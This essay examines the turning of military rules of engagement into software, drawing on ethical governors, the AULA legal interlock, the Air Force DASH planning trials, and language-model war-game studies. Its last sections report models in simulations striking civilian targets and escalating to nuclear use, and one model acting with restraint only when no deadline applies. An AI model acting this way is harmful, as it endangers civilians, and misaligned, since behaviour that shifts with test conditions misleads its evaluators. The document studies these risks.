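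Line 4 would classify some harmless people as hostile and miss some attackers. A farmer who is hard of hearing and carries an old rifle home past the post meets all four conditions, while an attacker whose weapon is out of sight does not. If the programmer drops the condition about being armed, the software will catch that attacker but also every driver who misunderstands a hand signal. Adding conditions only trades one kind of mistake for another, because "hostile intent" is open-textured and a case may depend on facts nobody listed, such as that it is market day or that the same man walked past yesterday. A machine-learning model trained on officers' past judgments would probably handle ordinary cases better than four fixed conditions, but it would also learn those officers' mistakes and would have no correct answer to learn where they disagreed.

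Line 5 has the fault of the governor's table.

Lines 3 and 6 conflict, though each is clear enough on its own. Suppose a patrol comes under fire from the far bank. The governor blocks an attack if any prohibition applies, so the vehicle next to the patrol would do nothing. If the programmer lets self-defence override every prohibition, a single misreading of hostile intent can lift the river, boundary and no-strike restrictions all at once. Air-defence systems have only seconds to resolve this kind of conflict.

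Ranking the rules by origin is better. Self-defence could then override limits the force adopted as policy, such as the river, but not limits that come from the laws of war, such as the ban on targeting civilians. The governor already stored each rule's origin, but the software used that field only to inform people. A ranking still can't settle a conflict between two rules of the same rank, such as an order to withdraw if the radio link fails and an order never to leave wounded soldiers unguarded.

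Orders can also conflict with rules. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, ask whether a machine should refuse a command that breaches humanitarian law or the ROE. The governor would in effect have refused by blocking the action. However, each rule had a switch that was also used for operator overrides, so the strength of the refusal depended on how tightly that switch was controlled.

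At 14:00, headquarters amends the card: the armed men at the north checkpoint are now local police, and nobody is to attack them. The governor would handle part of this change, because it checked all the active rules each time the robot proposed an action. But a vehicle that is out of contact will still have the old card. A plan that the software calculated at 13:30 may also have sent a supply truck on a longer route to avoid the checkpoint, and a new prohibition won't reroute the truck. The most awkward problem is that the sensors may have no category for "local police". A sergeant can tell a soldier to look for blue shirts, but a programmer would need a new detector that same afternoon. Vestner expects that AI may encourage more finely graded ROE that change more often, which would make cases like this more common and harder for people to oversee.

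### Twenty actions in a row

Small error rates become large ones over a whole plan. Suppose that software reads the rules correctly for 95% of actions. A rule with five conditions, each of which the software reads correctly 99% of the time, would give about that figure. If a plan has 20 actions and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × … (20 times) = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

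So nearly two plans in three contain at least one misreading. To get 95% of plans right, the software would need about 99.74% accuracy on each action. A reviewer who catches half of the errors raises the share of correct plans only from 36% to 60%. Among plans with 500 actions, the size of CADET's largest, about four in ten would contain a mistake even at 99.9% accuracy on each action.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the actions in one plan share a map, a no-strike list and a definition of hostile intent. In the extreme case, all 20 actions depend on a single reading, so the plan is entirely right 95% of the time and entirely wrong 5% of the time. The average is still one error per plan, as it is with independent errors, but the errors all occur in the same plans. Real plans will fall between these two cases. The harm also depends on the type of error. A wrongly blocked attack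 may only cause a delay, or it may leave a patrol without help, while a wrongly permitted one may kill civilians.

### Leaving the legal question to a lawyer

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, also argues in the Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022) that work so far suggests it is very hard to translate abstract, context-dependent legal concepts directly into code. Tax software does this in one narrow area. She finds a better model in criminal courts, where judges use algorithms to predict how dangerous a person is and then decide on bail or parole themselves.

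Her proposal has three phases. First, lawyers and programmers identify the rules that matter for a type of operation and the facts that bear on them. For a decision to detain someone as a security threat, the facts might include suspicious acts, age, past detentions, links to armed groups, tribal relationships and communications. Programmers then train the software on past cases with those features, and may set it to show only high-confidence predictions. Finally, military lawyers consider the prediction, decide whether the person meets the legal test, and advise the commander.

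For line 4 of the card, this means the software estimates whether the man is armed and a person decides whether he is hostile. This division of work is sensible when there is time for it, as there often is with detention or a planned strike, but a patrol at a river crossing has no lawyer to ask.

The listed features can be biased, though. If earlier patrols detained many innocent men from one tribe, "past detentions" and "tribal relationships" will both predict danger, and the lawyer will see a confident number without the history behind it. Hiding low-confidence predictions also encourages automation bias, because the lawyer mostly sees cases in which the software is right.

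Deeks expects building such software to be useful even if the software is inaccurate, because officials would first have to agree on which body of law applies and which facts count, and people outside the Defense Department could take part. Writing out the six-line card has this effect on a small scale by revealing the conflict between lines 3 and 6 before anyone is under fire.

### Legal tests as modules

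*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) returned to full formalisation, but with a cleaner structure than the governor's. It took the legal checks from NATO's targeting procedure and made each one a separate module, so a commander could delegate one check, such as minimising civilian harm, and keep the rest. Machine learning would supply the facts and forecasts, and explicit logic would apply the legal tests, so an investigator could see afterwards which test an option had passed.

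The model scores each option *d* on two "values", military advantage and the protection of civilians. Since nobody knows exactly what an attack will do, it uses averages. In a situation *s*, the expected level of a value *v* is

E[*v*] = Σ *p*(*r* | *s*, *d*) × *v*(*r*),

where the sum runs over every result *r* that has a reasonable chance of happening and *p* is its probability. An option must then pass five tests:

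- No other option offers the same military advantage with less harm to civilians.
- The harm is not excessive, which the model judges by a fixed ratio between the two values.
- No other option has a better balance of advantage to harm.
- The option reaches the minimum levels that the commander has set for each value.
- It uses no weapon that a treaty forbids.

The system ranks whatever is left by military advantage.

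Averages hide the risk of a catastrophe, which commanders care about. An attack certain to kill two civilians has the same expected death toll as one with a 2% chance of killing a hundred. The model treats the two alike unless its designers build an extra penalty for catastrophe into the values.

Tests that are each reasonable on their own can also combine to reject a lawful attack. Suppose option A has the best balance of advantage to harm but uses a banned munition, and option B is second best and lawful. Because the model runs its tests in parallel, A fails the treaty test, and B fails the third test because A has a better balance. The system would wrongly conclude that no lawful attack can meet the commander's goals. This mistake errs on the side of caution and is easy to fix by removing options that use banned weapons before comparing the rest.

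Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is simple once the numbers exist, but that producing them is hard. Every commander would rather cause five civilian deaths than ten, but commanders may well disagree about whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying a hotel with guests in it. The law allows for this disagreement because the legal test is only whether a reasonable attacker could have reached the judgment. The model, however, needs a single ratio, and whoever sets it decides every case. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?*, a companion paper from 2022, includes an experimental verification of the approach. Such experiments can show that the tests compute what their designers intended, but not that the input values are trustworthy.

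Zurek and colleagues suggest that the commander can supply those values each time, or the system can calculate them from a formula or from examples that people have labelled. They leave open whether the second option still counts as human control. It is control of a kind, but it would be exercised by programmers and annotators who know nothing about the attack in question.

### Rules as signed legal instruments

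In *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues proposed keeping the words and the code side by side. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register every AI system to a legal person responsible for it, such as a defence department, and attach "smart legal instruments" to the system. These are legal documents in ordinary language, and some of their paragraphs have a matching clause that software can run. The clause specifies only the conduct that the software must require or prevent, so it doesn't have to capture everything the paragraph means. For example, the boundary on the card would have a matching clause, though the word "excessive" might not.

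Defence planners would write a mission plan as an ordinary operation order and add clauses, each stating a condition, an act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. The rules of engagement and the commander's intent would become clauses too, and an officer's approval would serve as the signature. A component called the legal interlock would then check each action before it happened and return one of four verdicts: allow, deny, escalate to a responsible person, or forward to another part of the system for a decision. A machine-learning model could help with provisions that nobody had coded, but it could only make the verdict stricter. For some types of attack, several officers' interlocks would all have to allow the attack.

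This design fixes some of the governor's faults. It can return "escalate" when a line of the card is too hard for it to decide. It also records which version of a rule it applied in each verdict, so an inquiry could establish whether the vehicle at the north checkpoint had received the 14:00 amendment. A vehicle that lost contact would continue under its last version, and its authority would lapse at the limits of time, area and target type set in the plan. Intent is harder to express in this format, because each clause needs a condition that someone thought of beforehand, and commanders write statements of intent to cover situations nobody foresaw.

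Blycha and colleagues admit that the instruments are only as good as their drafting, and that poor drafting can do more harm than it prevents. They leave judgments of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. They also acknowledge that nothing prevents an officer from approving a request without thinking, although the approval goes on record against that officer, and that the problem of presenting requests at the volume and speed the system would generate is unsolved. This last problem matters most for the card. If 50 vehicles each escalate six actions an hour, officers will receive a question every 12 seconds on average.

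AULA also has no results yet. It is running in simulations, and Blycha and colleagues describe the failures that it should prevent "by construction" as design claims that still need a formal specification and a threat model. Their worked military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. The nearest evidence they cite comes from Australian public administration. Kereopa-Yorke and Praino put a layer of fixed rules around four language models that gave government advice, and it improved all four across about 12,600 scored responses. That supports keeping rules outside the model, at least for advice, where a wrong answer can be corrected later. But in a related study, a rule layer that treated every source in its registry as authoritative was more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in those sources than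 a system without the layer, until the researchers added an integrity check.

### Machines and frightened soldiers

Soldiers' conduct may be a better standard for machines than perfect rule-following. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin expects machines to behave better than soldiers in war, but not perfectly. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. It feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge. It may have better sensors and combine more reports in less time. It can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. This may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working alongside soldiers could also report violations, and their presence might deter some.

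For evidence of how human troops behave, Arkin relies on a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Just under 10% said their unit modified the ROE to accomplish the mission. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond.

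These figures show that robots shouldn't be compared with soldiers who always follow the rules. But they mostly concern cruelty and indiscipline, and a robot that never abuses prisoners may still mistake a farmer for a fighter. The survey provides little evidence of how often soldiers misidentify people or misjudge proportionality, the errors that formal rules handle worst. Arkin's point about self-preservation is his strongest because it doesn't require the machine to understand anything. However, it works only if commanders are willing to lose the machine, and it doesn't help when the machine is guarding people.

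Emotion can also restrain soldiers. Arkin cites a much-disputed US Army finding from the Second World War that only 15% of the men interviewed had fired at enemy positions, though 80% had the chance to. He takes it as a sign of how hard it is to make people fight. It also suggests that many soldiers are reluctant to kill, which is a restraint missing from a rule that convoys "must be engaged".

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, sets out and disputes two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that killing is acceptable only when done by someone who can suffer for it and risk sacrifice, an objection that no error rate could answer. The second is that machines will never comply with the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. This is a prediction, so evidence can count against it. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the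 Law*, makes the prediction more specific. Following abstract rules requires handling very different kinds of rules, words whose meaning varies, and reasoning that can't stay within one part of a situation, all of which came up within six lines of the card.

On the other side, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) contends that critics misread the principle of distinction and define autonomous weapons too broadly. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller (2022) compare machines with human soldiers and call those who insist that machines can never comply "techno-pessimists". Comparison is the right method for the second objection, but it has to include how far each error spreads, which average error rates leave out. A soldier's misreading of a rule usually affects one patrol, whereas a mistake in shared software can affect every vehicle on the same day.

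Arkin's more recent work goes part of the way towards a test. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a plan to run a weapon system through many simulated variants of a mission, including the old convoy scenario. The system would be scored on the difficulty of the case, the system's capabilities and what it does. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means it meets a minimum defined by a military lawyer. Higher numbers show improvement on that minimum, and letters mark extra ethical capabilities, such as deliberately reducing civilian harm. The US defence research agency DARPA funds the project, which is still building the structure behind the scores.

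However, the scores measure machines against a lawyer's minimum standard rather than soldiers' actual performance, so they can't show on their own that machines do better than soldiers. To test that, researchers would need to give soldiers and software the same cases, using real, incomplete sensor data, and have legal officers judge the decisions without knowing who made them. The cases should include conflicting rules and amendments that arrive halfway through. Researchers would need to count wrongful attacks separately from failures to protect, since a machine that never fires would otherwise score very well, and to report how often the judges disagreed. They should also test soldiers who use the software as an adviser, because armed forces are more likely to use it that way first.

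## Measuring machine-made plans against human staffs: the US Air Force DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), that compared human staffs with planning software on similar problems. At unclassified sites in Las Vegas, companies built tools and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, tried them out.

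The software was far faster than the human staffs in each trial, and in the third the best tool also made fewer mistakes. The main accounts are press releases by Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, and officers' remarks to reporters. They establish the software's speed but contain little evidence on whether its plans served a commander's objective or complied with the rules of engagement.

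### DASH-1: listing what a crew could do

The first sprint took place in April 2025. Four companies and a team of Air Force programmers built the software, which had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield, such as an enemy unit to strike or a friendly one to resupply.

Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, describes a test in which US and Canadian battle managers first went through a combat scenario with their usual tools and training, then faced a similar but not identical scenario with the new software. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the effort, reported that people working with the software made decisions seven times faster on average. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and produced three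 times as many valid solutions. Cannon said that "machine answer errors were on par with human error."

The crews always worked without the software first, so they had practised on a similar scenario before using it. Practice probably explains some of the improvement, but hardly a factor of seven. A more serious problem is that the speed figure covers people and software working together, while the error figure covers only the software's own answers. A team that accepted all of those answers would have made about as many errors as the crews alone, and fewer if it had caught half of the software's errors. Henley's account gives no error rate for the team's work, which is what a commander would receive.

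The recommendations were supposed to stay within limits such as the rules of engagement. Henley gives no figure for how often they did.

### DASH-2: ten options in eight seconds

In July 2025, six companies and the Air Force programmers built tools for the narrower task of choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. A battle manager doing this by hand considers the target, nearby forces, the weather and the risk to civilians, and may need to combine a weapon on one aircraft with a second weapon, an intelligence aircraft and a data link. The scenario also included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes how the software read each tasking order and returned a ranked list, often with reasons for the ranking.

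Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team behind the trials, told reporters that staff took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action and the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) turned this into the widely quoted claim that the software was 400 times faster. The arithmetic is right, but the ratio depends on what one divides by:

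| What is compared | Staff | Software | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole batch | 960 seconds | 8 seconds | 120 |
| Time per option | 320 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 400 |
| Time per option if a person then checks each software option for one minute | 320 seconds | 60.8 seconds | About 5 |

The last row is hypothetical and favors the staff, because it assumes that nobody needs to check their three options. At two minutes per check, the machine's ten options would take eight seconds to generate and 20 minutes to check, which is longer than the staff needed to write three.

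The Air Force's own figure was much lower. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team by then, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations "sixteen-fold faster". Sixteen times eight seconds is only about two minutes, so Ohlund and Claude can't have been comparing the same times. Perhaps Ohlund's figure includes the time people spent reading the list and choosing from it.

Accounts of quality differ too. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reported accuracy on a par with human performance. Claude said the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable COAs". In his example, from The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. The weapon might suit the target on a clear day, so a reviewer has to know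 both the forecast and how the sensor works to see the problem.

Both accounts could be true if the staffs made about as many mistakes as the tools, or if some tools did much better than others. For one company's tool, about 70% of recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that correcting a single algorithm would have raised this above 90%. If he was right, most of that tool's bad options had the same cause. Programmers can remove many such errors at once, but a commander can't count on a long list to include a valid option, because a tool that ignores cloud can recommend ten infrared weapons in a row.

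Claude blamed the short development time and expected later versions to account for the weather. That is reasonable, since the developers had two weeks and AI models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. The 70% result therefore does not establish a limit on what such software can do.

### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

The third sprint, in September 2025, required whole courses of action. Planning a bomber's attack, for example, meant comparing several approach routes that differed in their risks and in their need for refuelling, electronic support and suppression of air defences. Other problems included moving aircraft whose home base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy vessel that was adrift. Six companies and the Air Force programmers again supplied tools, and British operators joined the Americans and Canadians.

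Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* quotes the result that has since become the strongest argument for these tools. Human staffs typically took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and only 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took under a minute, and the best tool reached 97% validity. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant AI outputs).

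In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund himself gave reasons not to read too much into the comparison. The organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the site was unclassified, everyone worked with approximations of the networks and performance data that crews normally use. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ran from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer statistics. The people often forgot or misremembered its contents, while the computer, Ohlund said, does not forget.

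Weather, which had exposed the faults in DASH-2, played a smaller part. The simulation could not fully model it, so people announced effects such as a closed airfield. The software may therefore have had few chances to repeat the infrared mistake.

Comparing the best of several tools with typical human performance also favours the machines. Suppose that seven equally good tools each have a true success rate of 85% and write 30 options. There is a nearly three in ten chance that at least one tool gets 29 or more right, a score of about 97%. The Air Force did not publish how many options each tool produced, so outsiders cannot tell how much luck contributed. But luck alone would not lift a tool from 48% to 97%, and a tool with a true rate of 85% would still have beaten these crews easily. The machines' advantage was probably real in this setting, though perhaps smaller than the headline figures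 suggest.

### What "viable" measures

The releases don't define "viable" or identify who judged it. Ohlund mentions risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, so a viable option is probably one that the available forces could carry out with a reasonable chance of success. Measuring this is useful, because a plan that leaves aircraft without enough fuel can't achieve its objective, but it is a much narrower standard than carrying out the commander's intent within the ROE.

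Suppose that in the drifting-ship problem the commander wants to recover the ship without starting a fight, and the ROE allow force only against a hostile act or hostile intent. One option sends fighters to sink the approaching patrol boats. The fighters have enough fuel, carry suitable weapons and can arrive in time, so a judge who checks only whether the option would work could mark it viable, even though it breaks the rules and defeats the commander's purpose. The accounts don't establish whether the DASH judges would have passed such an option.

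They also do not say whether the judges knew which options came from software. The CADET researchers had disguised their plans to keep that knowledge from biasing the judges. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the operators who used the tools in a follow-up trial in May 2026 also served as "expert evaluators". If the Air Force did the same in 2025, some judges may have been scoring tools they had helped to improve.

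The share of options that are viable also differs from the share of problems solved. A crew that writes three options, each with a 48% chance of being viable, will have at least one viable option about 86% of the time if the chances are independent. The crews were therefore better off than the 48% figure implies, provided that somebody could tell the good options from the bad ones.

These accounts omit the scores of the other tools in DASH-3, the number of crews, the spread of their results and any score for people working with the software. None gives the number of options that broke the ROE in any of the three trials, though the Air Force may have tested compliance without reporting it. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a later sprint, in July 2026, included "real-time changes in the rules of engagement". That is the right kind of test for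 software that may keep using old rules after they change, but Henley gives no results.

### Thunderforge and the 36% claim

Thunderforge, a programme for larger headquarters, concerns plans that staffs may work on for much longer than the minutes-long decisions in DASH. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead it. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the prototype combines Scale AI's agents, Anduril's Lattice software and Microsoft's language models, and its first users are the Indo-Pacific and European Commands. The software is supposed to help staffs manage information, draft plans and compare courses of action in simulations. Indo-Pacific Command planned to use it in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming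 exercise*.

The best-known figure about the programme's benefits, a 36% saving of time, is poorly sourced. It appears in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on Defense One's site that advertises the company's eBook. In October 2026, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) presented the figure as reporting by Breaking Defense, in an item that also described the eBook. The item credited "independent testing by a leading defense research organization" and added that the teams' work was as good as or better than that of control groups. It names neither the organisation nor the study, and the study doesn't appear to be public.

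The two versions also differ in scope. Newsroom America's item refers to mission analysis, the early stage in which a staff works out what its orders require. Scale AI advertises a cut in "strategic and operational planning time", which covers much more. If mission analysis took a quarter of that time, cutting it by 36% would shorten the whole process by only 9%.

A 36% saving is plausible and far more modest than the DASH figures, but Scale AI has a large commercial interest in it. Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported that the Pentagon awarded the company a $500 million contract in May 2026, five times the size of a deal from the previous September. The figure remains a vendor's claim until somebody publishes the tasks, the number of teams and how the testers judged quality.

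One published comparison of mission analysis at least describes its setup. A team of 14 students worked from Army manuals, and a team of two students built AI agents on Palantir software (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Like the Fort Leavenworth trial of CADET, the comparison had only one team on each side, so it can show little more than that a very small team with agents is worth trying.

### From writing plans to checking them

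In DASH-2, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review those for a single problem and nearly 17 hours to review one company's full set. If only 70% were valid, about 90 of the 300 solutions to each problem would not work.

The software ranks such a list, and the user looks at the top few options. A commander who needs any workable plan can check options from the top until one passes. At 70% validity this takes between one and two checks on average, so the software would still save a lot of time. But the user depends on the ranking to put the important options near the top, and the only plan that keeps a bridge standing may be in 40th place. Ohlund said the tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the evolving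 situation. The accounts don't explain how the developers turned intent into an order of preference.

A ranked list can also influence people who do look further, through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or proposal one sees. A crew shown three airstrikes may spend its time improving the best one and never ask whether jamming a radar would have been enough. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, told Henley that the AI provided "a solid starting point to build from", and that some outputs were about 80% solutions. She found this useful, and often it will be, but anchoring is also most likely in this situation because the missing 20% may require a different plan. None of the published results measured anchoring. Researchers could do so by showing different crews the same options in different orders and comparing their choices.

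Checking was harder still in the May 2026 trial, where the Air Force connected three tools from different companies. The first proposed actions against a target, the second ranked weapons for each action, and the third added the supporting forces. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, a captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now finish five or six in that time. That is about ten minutes per tasking, including any checks.

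It is also an example of layered automation. If the second tool picks an infrared weapon for a cloudy day, the third will add refuelling, jamming and escorts for it. The reviewer then receives a complete, well-organised plan built around the wrong weapon. The details may all be correct for that weapon, which makes the plan look more careful than the recommendation alone would.

Finding such faults takes expertise that the staff may lack. The battle managers in DASH-2 came from the Air Force, but in the scenario they had to judge ships, satellites and cyber tools. One of them, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, told DefenseScoop that he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' systems. He thought this made the software more necessary, because it could suggest options he would never have considered. He was right, but the same lack of training would have made it hard for him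 to notice when a suggestion was wrong, so staff are least able to check the software where it helps them most.

Over time the staff may know even less if software takes over the drafting, because officers learn to spot impractical plans partly by writing them and having someone correct them. A headquarters will then need another way to train its reviewers. As part of their work on COA-GPT, Army researchers plan to study how generative AI changes planning staffs' responsibilities, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

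One response to the bottleneck is to have commanders check less. Scale AI argues that commanders who manually review every data packet create a "fatal bottleneck", and that they should move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they set the intent and direct the machine's logic. This approach is sensible for raw data, since no commander could read it all. Applied to finished plans, it would turn the AI from an adviser into a system that acts under supervision. Claude drew the opposite lesson from DASH-2 and wanted a person to confirm that each plan was viable and to make the decision.

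### The case that people plan worse

Defenders of the tools can reply that critics who raise these worries assume the human alternative is competent. In DASH-3, slightly more than half of the crews' options failed, and a commander who insisted on human planning would have waited 19 minutes for them. People also anchor on their own first ideas, and Air Force crews tend to think of aircraft first. An officer reviewing a colleague's plan at the end of a long shift may also miss the cloud.

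This is a strong argument against keeping the software out of headquarters altogether. Ohlund's caveats weaken it only a little. The crews would surely have done better on familiar problems with their own networks, but a war against a capable enemy would produce plenty of unfamiliar problems and damaged networks.

The 97% result is a much weaker argument for dropping the checks, because the tool wrote options for only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's method for turning a problem into an executable plan. If every step were 97% reliable and the errors were independent, about a third of finished plans would contain at least one mistake. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

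The winning tool also relied on careful preparation by its developers, who had standardised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written parts of the briefing into a form the software could use. In a war those 20 pages would keep changing, and somebody would have to prepare them again each time, under the same pressure that made the crews forget what they had read.

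## What language models do with broad objectives in simulated crises

The DASH tools handled tasks that somebody had already narrowed to a target, a route or a damaged airfield. Other researchers have given language models a country's general aims and let them choose every action, from opening talks to bombing a city. Few of the scenarios called for nuclear weapons and none called for attacks on civilians, yet some models chose both. How often they did so depended on the model, the wording of the situation and, to a surprising extent, chance.

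### Ninety runs of an air war

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had a language model control all six fictional countries in a simulated crisis. Each run used a single model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 or Meta's Llama 3.1. The crisis begins when Oceana launches a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland. Paxon, a distant power with ties to Eastland, puts its forces on alert, two other countries step up patrols, and the sixth tries to mediate.

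Each country received a paragraph of aims and attitudes instead of an order. Oceana wanted to achieve its objectives before outsiders stepped in and regarded most diplomacy as stalling. Eastland wanted to restore deterrence as fast as possible. On each of 14 days, every country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a fixed menu of 30. Fifteen were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use (civilian and military) targets such as ports and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Another language model then summarised the consequences for the next day's briefing.

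Drinkall ran the war 30 times with each model, setting ten of those runs in each of three regions:

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Llama 3.1 was reliably more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 to strike a civilian target at least once. The gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 could be due to chance, as could all the differences in dual-use strikes. Moving the war from the South China Sea to Eastern Europe or the Middle East made no reliable difference to civilian strikes.

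The instructions that Drinkall published contain no rules of engagement and don't mention the law of war. They told the models to treat their decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives, and the menu described the strike on a refugee camp as "causing extensive civilian harm". The benchmark therefore measures what a model does with an aim when no limits are stated, but it can't show how well a model follows rules of engagement. Drinkall did not run the obvious companion test, which would add one sentence forbidding attacks on civilian objects and count the strikes again.

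The models mostly avoided civilian targets. Six countries making three moves a day make 252 moves over 14 days, and random choices from the menu would have directed about 43 of them against civilians. Even Llama 3.1 averaged fewer than four. But a low rate does not make attacks on hospitals lawful, and if a planning system proposed bombing a hospital in one of every six wars, someone would still need to catch the proposal.

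The strikes also came in clusters. Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90 per run, but all of them fell in about five of its 30 runs, an average of more than five per affected run. Llama 3.1 had about the same number per affected run. The models thus differed mainly in how often a run had any strikes. After the first strike, several more usually followed, possibly because each day's briefing included the history so far, so an attack on a hospital became part of the situation every country was responding to.

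Civilian strikes became more common as the war went on. The share of days with at least one rose from 2.5% in days 1–4 to 10.9% in days 5–9 and 25.3% in days 10–14. For Llama 3.1, the share in days 10–14 was 47.3%. Retaliation may explain the rise, but each briefing also gave the day number out of 14, so the models may have treated the last day as a deadline. A test of only the opening move would have missed most of the civilian strikes.

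Drinkall also gave every dual-use and civilian target an expected death toll, ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average expected toll of the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 early in the war to 27.7 late in it. Drinkall based the estimates on three of the deadliest recorded incidents for each type of target, so they are useful for comparing models but don't predict casualties.

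The scenario lacks detail, as Drinkall acknowledges, and half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to choose them. The test was also easier than real targeting because every target was accurately labelled, whereas in war civilians also die when someone mistakes a school or clinic for a military building. A model that never chose "civilian hospital" from this menu could still bomb a hospital that its database listed as a barracks.

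### The 2024 studies and what came after

Drinkall adapted the method and code of *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). That paper tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model ran eight simulated countries, which chose from 27 actions over 14 days. All five models escalated at first, even in a scenario that began without an attack, and none reliably de-escalated afterwards. Nuclear strikes made up about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions, and it justified one of them with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The share was about 0.2% or less for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons.

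Another study from that year, *Human vs. Machine* by Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models of the time with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

Those models are long out of date, and the GPT-4-Base result reflects missing safety training more than the behavior of any product an armed force would buy. The best evidence on whether newer models behave better comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as advisers to a nuclear-armed state in 76 crisis scenarios. The models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear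 use. Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its responses and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

That sounds fairly reassuring, but Payne tested GPT-5.2 as well and found something very different.

### Nuclear crises with a deadline

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 crises between two nuclear-armed states. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions were scored on a scale from complete surrender to nuclear attack on cities. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

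In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne classes as tactical nuclear use. That count appears to include threats against cities, which rank above a limited nuclear strike on the escalation ladder, so actual use may have been less common. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved concession or withdrawal.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it played with restraint and never won. Its median peak was 175 on the escalation ladder, the score for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline, its median peak was 900, between threatening cities and giving a final nuclear warning, and it won six of eight games. An evaluator who had seen only the games without a deadline would have judged it the safest of the three models.

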